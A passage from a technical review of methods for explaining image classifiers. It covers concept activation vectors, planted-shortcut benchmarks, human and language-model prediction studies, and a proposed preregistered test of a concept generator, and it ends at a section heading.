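They repeated the comparison on BAM, a set of more realistic images made by pasting objects, such as dogs, onto photographs of scenes. Its 90,000 training images balance ten kinds of object across ten kinds of scene, so the object does not help predict the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Irrelevant concepts again tended to get TCAV scores of 0 or 1, while their ICS values were close to zero. Flipping the concept pictures and varying their colours and contrast improved the MCS for ICS in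 most layers, but did not consistently improve it for TCAV.

The MCS may slightly understate TCAV's performance here, because it uses the highest of ten class scores. If an irrelevant concept scored 0 or 1 at random for each class, independently, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of the ten scores was 1. The MCS would then be 0, although the irrelevant scores average 0.5. Real scores aren't independent, but at least one high score is still more likely when there are more classes.

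Both experiments are too easy for a concept generator in another respect. The two networks see the same images, but their classes have different names. A person or a language model told only that one network sorts bars by colour and the other by orientation could explain both correctly without examining either. TCAV makes no use of class names, so they did not help it. A generator that starts from the class name needs a harder test, in which the names stay the same, as in the captions experiment.

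### A shortcut that nobody suspects

The researchers in these experiments knew what they had planted and made a CAV for it, but an auditor usually doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation. They planted artefacts in training images to get models that verifiably relied on them, then tried three kinds of explanation: scores for parts of the input, concept activation, and rankings of the training images.

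The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know about the artefact, particularly a hard-to-see one such as a blurred background. The scores for parts of the input could also make a model appear to rely on an artefact when it didn't.

For TCAV this is easy to understand, since a user who never thinks of blur won't collect blurred pictures. Concept generators could help with this problem. RLPO produced "blurry image" as a concept for "tiger", so a generator can at least propose blur.

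RLPO could propose "blurry image" even if the classifier didn't rely on blur, because its seed prompts would be the same either way. Only the later search and the scores could reveal the difference. A fair test would run the generator on one classifier with planted blur and one without, and check whether "blurry image" ranks much higher for the first.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it evaluates explanations of models with and without a planted signal. But an auditor normally has only one model, and so can't compare its explanations with those of a clean version.

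### Predicted importance and measured effects

Newer work puts thousands of candidate concepts through this kind of test. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, study models that take text and images and answer in text. Their method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), works as follows:

1. CLIP scores how well each image matches each word on a long list, such as the 10,000 most common English words.
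2. For each word, a linear model learns to predict those scores from the network's activations. Its weights give the CAV.
3. VCR computes the sensitivity of the answer's log-probability along that vector and averages it over the images. Unlike TCAV, it keeps the size of each sensitivity.
4. It repeats the process on resampled images and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of words.

Janizek and colleagues made artificial images with eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. For each pair, they trained models to answer "positive" or "negative" and varied how strongly the features were linked to the answer, from always positive to always negative. Eight pairs, five strengths and ten resampled training sets gave 400 models.

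They measured each feature's real effect on 200 test images in which the two features varied independently:

$$\text{effect} = \text{average } P(\text{positive} \mid \text{present}) - \text{average } P(\text{positive} \mid \text{absent})$$

Unlike the same comparison on ordinary photographs, this measures a causal effect, because the researchers decided which features each image would have.

The test images and class names stay the same while the models' reasons change, and the class names give no clue to those reasons. A method that didn't use the model would therefore give a feature the same score at every strength. VCR's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the measured effects, so they accounted for about 28% of the variation in those effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. VCR failed on the other two, top/bottom and left/right, so it is unreliable for concepts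 that depend on position.

A much simpler method did slightly better. It ignored the activations and correlated CLIP's scores for a word with the model's answers. This worked because the features varied independently in the test images, so a feature could be correlated with the answers only if it affected them.

Janizek and colleagues therefore trained 60 more models for a harder test. During training, feature A appeared in every positive image and no negative one, while feature B appeared in 10% of the positive images and 90% of the negative ones, so the models could learn to treat B as evidence against "positive". In the test set, B appeared in 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones. Because B now tended to appear alongside positive answers, the simple method gave it a negative score for only 18% of the models, while VCR did so for 92%.

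This is among the best evidence that a method based on CAVs can detect what a model uses when the photographs suggest otherwise. But in calculating the 92%, Janizek and colleagues counted a negative score for B as correct for every model. A alone was enough to give the right answer in training, so some models may have ignored B, and for those the right score would be zero. Grading each score against the concept's measured effect on that model would be more informative.

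The names of the concepts caused another problem. The researchers had expected the words "empty" and "filled", and "striped" and "solid", to matter, but these were not significant. They looked at which words did score highly and instead used "loops" and "spots" for the first pair and "bars" and "cube" for the second.

The new names make sense, since the striped shapes were rectangles with vertical stripes. But a user who tested only "striped" would have concluded that stripes didn't matter to models that had been trained to use them. Choosing the names after seeing the results also inflates the correlations for these two pairs. Janizek and colleagues could have avoided this by choosing the names with one group of models and calculating the correlations with another.

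### Known rules for the images, unknown reasons for the model

A classifier might sort images by something other than the rules used to generate them. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) built images from exact rules. They scattered 16 kinds of pattern, with invented names such as Alorn and Krad, over tiled backgrounds, and defined three classes with two rules each. One rule for the class "Kallow" requires Alorn or Vornex, plus Krad or Zandool, and forbids four other patterns. Invented names are useful here because nobody can guess from "Kallow" which concepts would sound right.

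Their method, FLUENT, trains a separate detector for each concept. It combines the detectors' outputs with the classifier's label, allows for how often each is wrong, and selects the rule that fits best. With the best of 12 networks, it selected the right rule for 96.7% of the images.

One of the weaker networks, a ResNet-50, named the correct class for only 39.0% of the images, little better than the 33% expected from guessing. FLUENT still selected the right rule for 69.7% of the images, and a rule belonging to the right class for 85.3%. So for at least 46% of the images, the selected rule can't be the reason for the classifier's answer, because the rule led to the correct class and the classifier gave a wrong one.

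Mirhaji and colleagues say that FLUENT interprets an image in an expert's terms and doesn't reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. They also say that they didn't rule out shortcuts in the backgrounds. The experiment would be misleading as a test of faithfulness, because a method can do well just by describing the images correctly.

To turn it into such a test, the researchers would need to find out what the classifier learned. They could remove the only Krad from an image whose rule requires one, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the classifier's label changes. They could also change the background and one of the four patterns that no rule mentions, neither of which should affect the label. If the classifier fails these checks, the written rule is the wrong standard for judging explanations of its decisions.

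The check has to cover individual images as well as class averages, because a model can have different reasons for different images of the same class. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show this with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and all the remaining digits were white. They grouped the zeros' saliency maps by similarity and found two clusters, which they interpret as classification by colour and by shape. A single score for "red" over the whole class would hide this difference.

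### Repairing a planted shortcut

An explanation that correctly identifies a shortcut should also help someone remove it. Delzer and Bender compare five ways of doing this on synthetic and real images. In one case, they added a watermark to every photograph, usually bolder on smiling faces, and trained a classifier to recognise smiles. The classifier learned to use the watermark.

The method most closely related to TCAV is P-ClArC. It finds a CAV $v$ for the watermark and gives every image the watermark component of an average clean image:

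$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v + (z \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $z$ is the average activation of the images without the confounding feature. This is the same operation as ablation with a realistic replacement value, but the change to the network is permanent. The user makes the CAV from images of one class only, to keep smiles out of the vector.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a repair has worked. Suppose the watermark fits the class in 950 of 1,000 test photographs and misleads in the other 50:

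| Test photographs | Number | Correct before repair | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark fits the class | 950 | 940 | 860 |
| Watermark misleads | 50 | 10 | 44 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 904 |

Overall accuracy falls from 95.0% to 90.4%, although the network now gets 88% of the misleading photographs right instead of 20%.

If the user changed only the component along $v$, the improvement is good evidence that the original network used this direction to take the shortcut. It's stronger evidence than a fall in the class score, because damage to the network would rarely correct its mistakes. As with ablation, the user should still compare the improvement with the result of the same repair for an unrelated concept.

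Repairs that retrain the network are weaker evidence about the original network. Group DRO trains it to do well on whichever group of images it handles worst, and DFR retrains the last layer on a small balanced set. Both methods need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. They don't use concept vectors, so they can succeed even if every CAV for the network is wrong.

RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity along the watermark's CAV. Low sensitivity afterwards mainly shows that the training worked, just as a high TCAV score does for RLPO. The network may still detect the watermark in another way. Accuracy on the misleading photographs is a better test because the penalty doesn't target it directly.

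Delzer and Bender found that repairs based on explanations generally did better than other repairs. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates altered images and adds them to the training data. This is encouraging for explanation-based repair in general, but it is little evidence for or against CAVs, since that method edits images instead of removing a concept vector.

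A repair can fail even when the explanation is right. Like any ablation, P-ClArC can damage overlapping concepts, so it works well only if the shortcut's direction is nearly perpendicular to those of the features the network should use. Delzer and Bender deliberately used small datasets with very few misleading images, as is common in medicine, which made it hard to choose the settings for a repair. When only five misleading photographs are available for that choice, each one changes the measured accuracy by 20 percentage points.

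### From planted cues to natural classifiers

Failure on a planted-concept model is stronger evidence against a method than success is in its favour. A method that reports an effect of colour in a three-layer network that doesn't use colour is unlikely to be more reliable in a much larger one. But success on coloured bars shows only that the method can find one strong cue in a plain image. Stripes on a real zebra come with fur, a mane and grassland, and a classifier trained on real photographs may combine many weak cues that always occur together.

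Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT on photographs of bees as well as artificial patterns, using rules about features such as fuzzy bodies and green heads for the bees. Of the four networks they feature, the one with the highest rule accuracy on the patterns, 96.7%, had the lowest on the bees, 84.3%. On the patterns, FLUENT's rules pointed to the right class far more often than the weakest classifiers did, but on the bees they did so less often than the classifier for all 12 networks. Rule accuracy doesn't measure quite the same thing in the two tests, because every bee in a group had the same target rule, whatever was visible in its photograph. Even so, the results give little reason to expect findings from artificial images to transfer to photographs.

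Researchers can make the test model more like the network they want to explain by adding the cue to the same kind of photographs and training the same kind of network on them. They can also make the cue more like a natural one, for example by using a faint texture on the animal instead of a star in the corner, and vary how reliably it predicts the label. These tests don't show what the original network relies on, so a concept found in that network still needs its own test.

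Janizek and colleagues took that further step when, after the artificial images, they applied VCR to a multimodal model that judged whether skin lesions were malignant. They tested it on lighter and darker skin, with and without labelled examples in the prompt. "Tattoo" or "purpura", a kind of bleeding under the skin, was among the top concepts in every setting except lighter skin with examples. The images that best matched these concepts showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy, not tattoos or purpura.

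From this, they predicted that ink would raise the model's probability of "malignant" in those three settings but not in the fourth. They tested this by drawing purple dots on computer-generated pictures of healthy skin, and the results matched the prediction in all four settings. They didn't test dots of another colour, which would have shown whether the model responds to ink in particular or to any small marks on the skin.

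## Whether people can predict the model from its concepts

Janizek and colleagues used an explanation to predict how a model would respond to purple ink, then checked the prediction. People can similarly study a classifier's concepts and then predict the classifier's output on new images, but most studies with human participants give them an easier task.

### Rating, identifying and predicting

In a rating study, participants judge whether concepts are clear, convincing or relevant, as they did in RLPO's surveys and FaCT's user study. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), 59 people judged whether five concept images suited each railway scene that an AI system had classified. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) use people's trust to validate a score for networks that compute the class from named concepts. They warn that such a network can reach high accuracy by relying on concepts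 that are wrong for the picture. People would rightly give low ratings to an accurate list of those concepts.

In an identification study, participants work out what a concept's images have in common. ACE's human tests took this form. *CRAFT* showed people five crops from one class, one of which belonged to a different concept. Experts found the odd one out 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. *ConEx* (2026) showed 58 participants a test image with one concept highlighted and asked them to choose the matching concept from five candidates. It also asked them to describe each concept they recognised in a word or two, and measured how similar the descriptions were.

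Both kinds of study measure how understandable the concepts are. Participants would rate and describe the same pictures the same way even if the classifier ignored every concept in them.

In a prediction study, the right answers are the classifier's own outputs, so they change when the classifier does. Researchers call the predictability of these outputs simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model.

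### How a prediction study works

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, developed a design that later studies applied to concepts:

1. The researchers run the classifier on images from two classes and record its outputs.
2. They put each participant in one group. One group gets explanations, another gets none, and a third gets sham explanations, which are heat maps made without the classifier.
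3. Participants study five images, each with the classifier's output and their group's explanation, if any. They don't see the true labels.
4. Participants see seven new images without explanations and predict the classifier's output for each.
5. Steps 3 and 4 happen three times in all, with more training images each time.

The score, called utility, compares the average accuracy of two groups:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without explanations}}$$

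Accuracy here means how often people's predictions match the classifier's outputs, even when those outputs are wrong. If people trained without explanations correctly predict 60% of the outputs and people trained with them correctly predict 75%, utility is 75/60 = 1.25.

The test images come without explanations because an explanation can give away the answer. If a heat map were red for every "wolf" and blue for every "husky", people could predict the classifier's outputs perfectly without learning how it works. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants inferred a text classifier's outputs from the explanations and got 98% and 87% right on two tasks. Some of that accuracy may come from explanations that gave away the answer.

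Separate groups are useful because people who predicted first without explanations and then with them might improve just through practice. The sham group shows whether having something extra to look at makes people pay more attention.

The test also needs images that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier labels any picture with grassland "zebra" and everything else "horse". A participant who believes the plausible but false explanation "stripes" will predict the true animal every time.

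| Classifier's mistakes in 20 test images | Participant told "stripes" | Participant told "grassland" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |

With only two mistakes, the false explanation looks nearly as good as the true one. With ten, it does no better than guessing.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed screening. The study used three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that untrained people can't easily tell apart. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The classifier was wrong on half of the images in the first and third tasks, where participants might already know the animals.

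They tested six kinds of heat map but no concept methods. *CRAFT* then added two concept methods, ACE and CRAFT itself, using the same tasks. The table gives some of the utility scores from both papers.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham heat map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
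| ACE concepts | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT concepts | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT concepts with heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the husky task, people trained with CRAFT's concepts and heat maps predicted 94% of the classifier's outputs, compared with 62% without explanations. They couldn't have done this just by recognizing the animals, so the result is good evidence that the explanations conveyed something true about the classifier. But this is an easy case because one visible cue drives most of the decisions.

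None of the explanations helped participants predict how the classifier would label the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps fail there because they show which parts of an image affect the decision, but not which features of those parts matter. If both kinds of fox have their ears highlighted, the participant still doesn't know which ear shape matters. People who saw ACE's concepts, which are supposed to identify such features, predicted only 46–48% of the outputs correctly, compared with about 60% for people who saw no explanation.

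Colin and colleagues also compared utility with a deletion test of the same heat maps. The maps that scored well on deletion were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. This may be because deletion creates unfamiliar images, or because people can't use everything a faithful map contains. Either way, a prediction study is still needed even when a map scores well on deletion.

### CRAFT's gain disappears in a later study

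*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with 465 participants, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers. The paper's own method finds a small set of final-layer activations that reproduces the classifier's prediction. It then blurs parts of the image until one of those activations drops below a threshold, and draws a box around the blurred region.

| | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
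|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy without explanations | 68% | 89% | 86% |
| Utility of ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Utility of CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Utility of VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic did significantly better than every other condition on the husky task. On the otter task it did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, though only 18 people in that task saw its explanations. On the fox task, no method did better than showing people no explanation.

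High accuracy without explanations leaves little room for improvement. Someone who predicts 89% of the outputs without them can reach a utility of at most 1.12, so VisionLogic's 1.10 is close to the maximum. Such high accuracy also suggests that participants could learn the rule from the examples alone or that their own knowledge of the animals was enough. A study should therefore report accuracy with and without explanations, along with the ratio, and separate the images the classifier got right from those it got wrong.

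CRAFT's utility on the husky task was 1.53 in the first study and 0.89 in the second. The two studies used different images and displayed the concepts differently. Geng and colleagues showed every method's concepts as boxes on the image to keep the comparison fair, whereas the best CRAFT result had come from concept pictures combined with heat maps. A participant who sees a box around a patch of snow and part of a dog can't tell which of the two matters. A prediction study tests the concepts and their presentation together, so the lower score alone doesn't show that CRAFT's concepts were wrong.

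### Replacing people with a language model

Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. That is cheap for a human study but expensive for a generator with hundreds of classes and many possible settings. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human participants with a language model, which is given the concepts and examples of a text classifier's outputs and then predicts new outputs without explanations. Running 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7. Different language models ranked the explanation methods consistently, but the paper presents the approach as a way to choose which human studies to run, not as a replacement for them.

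A language model brings a lot of prior knowledge to the test. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave language models only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which means they matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

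$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

Two models can make mistakes on the same examples, so a test that includes mistakes also needs the no-explanation group to measure how much of the score comes from this overlap.

A bad explanation can score as well as a sensible one when the starting point is this high. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method represented "dentist" with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

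One remedy is to hide the class names behind labels like "Class 1", but the explanation can then help by revealing the names. To demonstrate this, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues invented an empty explanation whose only concept for each class is the class itself, so that "surgeon" explains "surgeon". It beat every real concept method. A concept generator could benefit in the same way. The language model can infer that Class 1 is "zebra" from pictures of stripes beside the label, even if the classifier recognises zebras by the grass.

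These experiments used text classifiers and language models with up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might make better use of the explanations, but it would probably also get more of the answers right without them.

### Treating the explanation as a hypothesis

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of programs trained to play a survival game. A language model reads an explanation of a program's behaviour and derives five hypotheses from it, each consisting of a claim, a change to the game and the action the program should then take. The researchers make each change, run the program and count the correct predictions.

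Explanations that a language model wrote without access to the program scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness. The strongest existing method scored 0.20 for faithfulness, and the study's method, which tests its claims on the program before answering, scored 0.46. The study's method has an advantage because the scoring uses the same kind of test. This is less of a problem than RLPO's use of TCAV scores, because the method keeps a claim only if the program behaves as predicted.

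The game programs had unusual goals, such as avoiding fights with monsters, that general knowledge wouldn't reveal. The result was different for familiar tables of data, such as medical and credit records. The evaluator had to predict whether a change would raise or lower a classifier's output, and guessing would score 0.50. Explanations written without access to the classifier scored 0.74, higher than the 0.70 for the researchers' own method. Both the language model and the classifier had learned that high glucose suggests diabetes.

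The researchers then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. The score for explanations written without access fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures), while the score for their own method stayed at about 0.7. For predictions of reoffending, the score without access fell from 0.78 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. After the change, general knowledge no longer gave the right answer, which exposed explanations that had only been plausible.

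For an image classifier, the evaluator could turn "it relies on stripes" into a prediction that painting stripes on a horse will raise the zebra score. But each explanation would then have a different test, and a vague or obvious claim may get an easy one. Using the same test images for every explanation would make the scores easier to compare. Kim, Mun and colleagues didn't check whether their scores match how well people predict the programs' behavior.

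### When a faithful explanation is too complex

A complete list of a network's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could use it to predict the network's output. Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much an explanation contains and how much of it people can understand, and utility is designed to reflect both. A low score may therefore mean that the explanation is false, that it is too complicated, or that 15 training images were too few to learn from. Participants may also understand a concept but be unable to see it in a new photograph, for example if it is a faint texture.

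One way to separate these causes is to run the same study on a planted-concept model, using a correct explanation with the same number of concepts and the same layout. If participants can't predict that model either, the format is too hard. If they can predict it but can't predict the original classifier from the generator's concepts, the concepts are more likely to be the problem. It also helps to check whether a weighted sum of the concepts, as in SURF, reproduces the classifier's outputs. If it does and people still can't predict them, the explanation probably contains the right information in a form that people can't use.

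Participants can also predict the classifier's decisions accurately when the explanation is wrong. Suppose the husky classifier relies on snow but the explanation names pine trees, and nearly every snowy photograph has pine trees. Participants who look for trees will predict the classifier's decisions very well. To catch the error, the test needs photographs of snow without trees and trees without snow.

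## Designing an experiment that a merely plausible method would fail

Two sound tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so an experimenter who runs every test available and reports only the most favourable result could make a poor method look faithful. To make the experiment convincing, the experimenter has to combine several tests and decide before running them what each result would mean.

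### Why sound tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct an example model with four input features. The model's score is 20 when all four are present. One explanation consists of features 2 and 3, and another of features 3 and 4.

| | Features 2 and 3 | Features 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with only these features | 7 | 6 |
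| Score without these features | 5 | 1 |

The first explanation does better on sufficiency, because keeping only its features lowers the score by 13, compared with 14 for the second. The second does better on comprehensiveness, another name for the necessity test, because deleting its features lowers the score by 19, compared with 15 for the first.

A third explanation gives the four features importances of 12, 3, 2 and 1, exactly the falls that result from removing each feature alone. It predicts those falls perfectly, but its top two features do worst on both of the other tests.

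Shanklin and colleagues argue that such reversals can occur without measurement error. A faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of important features could mean that the model depends on them or that they are enough to produce its output. Which claim to test depends on how people will use the explanation.

The main example is the list of reasons that American lenders must give when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. A procedure that splits joint effects equally assigns 2 each to short history and heavy use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the log-odds by 4. If the lender's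 figure for credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

The analysis covers importance scores and lists of input features, but not tests that alter the model. Concept-based explanations are just as ambiguous, though. Explaining a zebra classification by "stripes" could mean that the zebra score would fall without them, or that stripes alone would produce a high score.

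Measures of faithfulness also disagree on trained networks. *DocXEval* (2026) compares how these measures rank explanation methods for models that process documents. Five measures agreed closely, but two showed no correlation with the others.

### A verdict for each concept

Even a single measure can give different results for different concepts. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, tested two models that report concepts in photographs of the retina. MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model answers questions about them. The researchers blacked out parts of 40 photographs, ten from each of four collections, in 50 different ways per photograph. They then calculated the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence they had disturbed and how much the model's response changed. Averaged over the four collections, the correlations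 for one of two similar versions of the test were:

| Concept | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Blood vessels | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Lesions | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Optic disc | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| All three | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The overall averages are almost equal, but the results for vessels and lesions are opposite. For the vision-language model, the correlation was statistically significant for vessels in all four collections, but not for lesions or the optic disc in any. Yet its explanations for lesions barely changed when the researchers added a date to the photographs. They overlapped with the original explanations by 0.98 to 1.00, where 1 is complete overlap.

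The vessel result may be less impressive than it looks. Vessels cross most of the retina, so blacking out more of the picture usually removes more of them, and the model may be responding only to how much is missing. The test also examines the models' reports of concepts rather than whether a classifier's decision depends on them, and Mollapour and colleagues say that it doesn't provide causal proof. Still, the differences between concepts are a good reason to publish a result for each one, since a generator can be right about one concept, such as stripes, and wrong about another, such as mud.

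### Writing down the claim first

The following experiment is a proposal for testing a concept generator such as RLPO, and all the results in it are hypothetical. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim about a model's internals needs predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for success or failure. For zebras, the claim could be:

*In ordinary photographs of zebras, removing this concept lowers the network's zebra score, and at least part of the fall depends on the concept's CAV at the chosen layer.*

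This is a claim about dependence, which is usually what people mean when they say a network chose "zebra" because of the stripes. Showing that stripes are sufficient would take a separate test.

Before running the generator, the experimenters fix the network, the layer, the source of the photographs and the number of concepts. They also choose ten classes, because success on zebras alone is little evidence that the generator works on other classes. They use the class score as the output and decide how large an effect has to be to count. Publishing this plan makes later changes visible. Psychologists began publishing such plans after flexible analyses produced many false findings, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the practice for interpretability research.

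Each class has 200 photographs, split evenly between a search set and a final test set. Near-duplicates go into the same set. The generator and anyone adjusting its settings have access only to the search set. The test set includes photographs that the network misclassifies, since a faithful explanation should cover those too.

RLPO returns pictures, but an image editor needs an instruction in words. People who don't know the TCAV scores therefore name each concept before the test begins. If they can't agree on a name, the concept fails as an explanation in words, although its vector can still be tested by ablation.

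### Three lists of rival concepts

The generator's top five concepts for each class compete with three other lists of five.

The first list contains concepts that seem as plausible as the top concepts but have low scores. People who know nothing about the network rate how likely each candidate from the search is to be a reason for the label "zebra". The experimenters then pair each top concept with one that has a similar rating but a TCAV score close to that of random vectors. A score near 0 would not work because it suggests that the concept lowers the class score.

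A language model that can read images writes the second list. It gets the word "zebra" and the search photographs, so it has much the same information as the generator, except for access to the classifier.

The third list comes from running the whole search on a copy of the network whose weights after the tested layer are random. Many of that copy's concepts may have TCAV scores of 1.0, but this doesn't matter, because the experiment compares how much removing each concept affects the real network. One copy per class is enough for a conclusion across ten classes, though a conclusion about zebras alone would need about 20 copies.

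RLPO's published evaluation doesn't compare the effect of its concepts with that of any of these lists. In this experiment, the experimenters shuffle the lists together so that the people checking the edits can't tell which list each concept came from.

### The edit minus the sham

For each concept, the experimenters take 40 test photographs that contain it and make two versions of each, one with the concept removed and one with a sham edit. The primary outcome is the average fall in class score after the concept is removed minus the average fall after the sham edit. They also report how many test photographs contained the concept, because a concept that appears in only one photograph out of 50 explains few decisions, even if removing it has a large effect.

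Some edits will fail. Ding and colleagues allow one retry, which rescues about 20% of failed edits, and exclude the rest. These exclusions could bias the result. For example, stripes may be hardest to remove from close-ups, where the network may also rely on them most. The experimenters should therefore report the exclusions for each concept and drop both versions of a photograph if either fails.

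Repeating the experiment with a second image editor is a useful check. In Ding and colleagues' test of a vision-language model, changing the editor moved the model's score by only 0.01, whereas changing the language model that chose the features and judged the answers moved it by 0.06 to 0.08. But a classifier's class score may be more sensitive to small traces of editing than those judgements were.

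Suppose the results for zebras are:

| Source of the five concepts | Fall after edit | Fall after sham | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's top concepts | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Equally plausible, low-scoring | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Language model without the classifier | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Search on a randomised network | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The generator's average effect of 2.4 might come from stripes (6.2), the dark muzzle (3.9), grass (1.5), mud (0.3) and running (0.1). The first three have sizeable effects, while mud and running have almost none, so the first three should get a different verdict from the last two.

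Stripes are an obvious guess, and the language model proposed them too. Excluding stripes, the generator's four concepts average 1.45 and the language model's average less than 0.1. Most of the evidence that the generator learned something from this network therefore comes from the muzzle and the grass. The result for stripes is good evidence that the network uses stripes, but it doesn't show that the generator was needed to discover this.

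To pass, the generator has to beat each of the three lists by at least 0.5 in at least nine of the ten classes. If it were equally likely to win or lose against a list in each class, it would win nine or more about 1% of the time. The experimenters don't need to correct for making three comparisons, because the generator has to pass all of them. They do need a correction when they judge each of its 50 concepts separately.

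### Ablation and a blind test

Ablation tests the second part of the claim. The experimenters replace the concept's value with a realistic alternative, then compare the fall in class score with the effect of moving the same distance along the CAVs of unrelated concepts.

They also run the edited photographs through the network and measure where their activations fall along the CAV. Removing the stripes should move the activations away from "striped", while the sham edit should hardly move them. This takes little extra work, because the edited photographs already exist, and it checks whether the ablation and the edit are testing the same concept.

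The blind test uses ten pairs of classifiers like the pair with the yellow star. The two classifiers in each pair have the same class names, but only one relies on a planted cue as a shortcut. A colleague trains them and confirms this difference by adding the cue to new photographs and removing it.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) shows one way to plant the cues. The study trained networks for two extra passes through the data to respond to 12 triggers, including small patches, artistic styles and naturally occurring objects. Some triggers were meant to work on only one class. To keep the network from responding to these everywhere, the researchers also added them to pictures of other classes without changing the labels. Mixing several kinds of cue would make the blind test harder than using ten coloured stickers.

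The analysts receive both classifiers without knowing which is which, along with one set of photographs in which the cue is unrelated to the class. They run the generator on both classifiers, then say which one uses a shortcut and what the shortcut is. A language model that sees only the class names and photographs can only guess which classifier has the shortcut, because the names and photographs are the same for both. Requiring the analysts to report on one classifier before they receive the other would be closer to a real audit, though harder.

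*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar contest, in which entrants tried to help online workers identify planted triggers in large image classifiers. The entries set a new record on an existing benchmark, but reliable diagnosis remained difficult. Some current generators may well fail the blind test.

| Result | Claim it supports | Rival explanation it excludes | Outcome that would refute the method |
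|---|---|---|---|
| Edits lower the class score more than shams do | The network depends on the named concepts in these photographs | The editor damaged the pictures | No difference for most of the top concepts |
| Top concepts beat equally plausible, low-scoring ones | The generator's scores help to identify concepts that matter | Any sensible concept would do as well | A large enough lead in eight classes or fewer |
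| Top concepts beat the language model's | The generator learned something from the classifier | The class name and photographs were enough | A large enough lead in eight classes or fewer |
| Top concepts beat those from a randomised network | The trained weights guided the search | The search finds such concepts in any network | A large enough lead in eight classes or fewer |
| Ablation lowers the score more than equal moves along unrelated CAVs | The network uses this vector at this layer | Any change of that size would lower the score | None by itself, but equal falls would refute the claim about the vector |
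| Analysts identify the shortcut and the right classifier in nine of ten pairs | The explanation changes with the model's reasons | The explanation only suits the class | Eight correct pairs or fewer |

These cut-offs are strict. Eight correct pairs would be a good result and might justify a larger study, but someone guessing which classifier has the shortcut would get eight or more right about 5.5% of the time. "Refute" here means that the method failed to meet the standard its users had set, not that every concept it found was wrong.

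### When the results disagree

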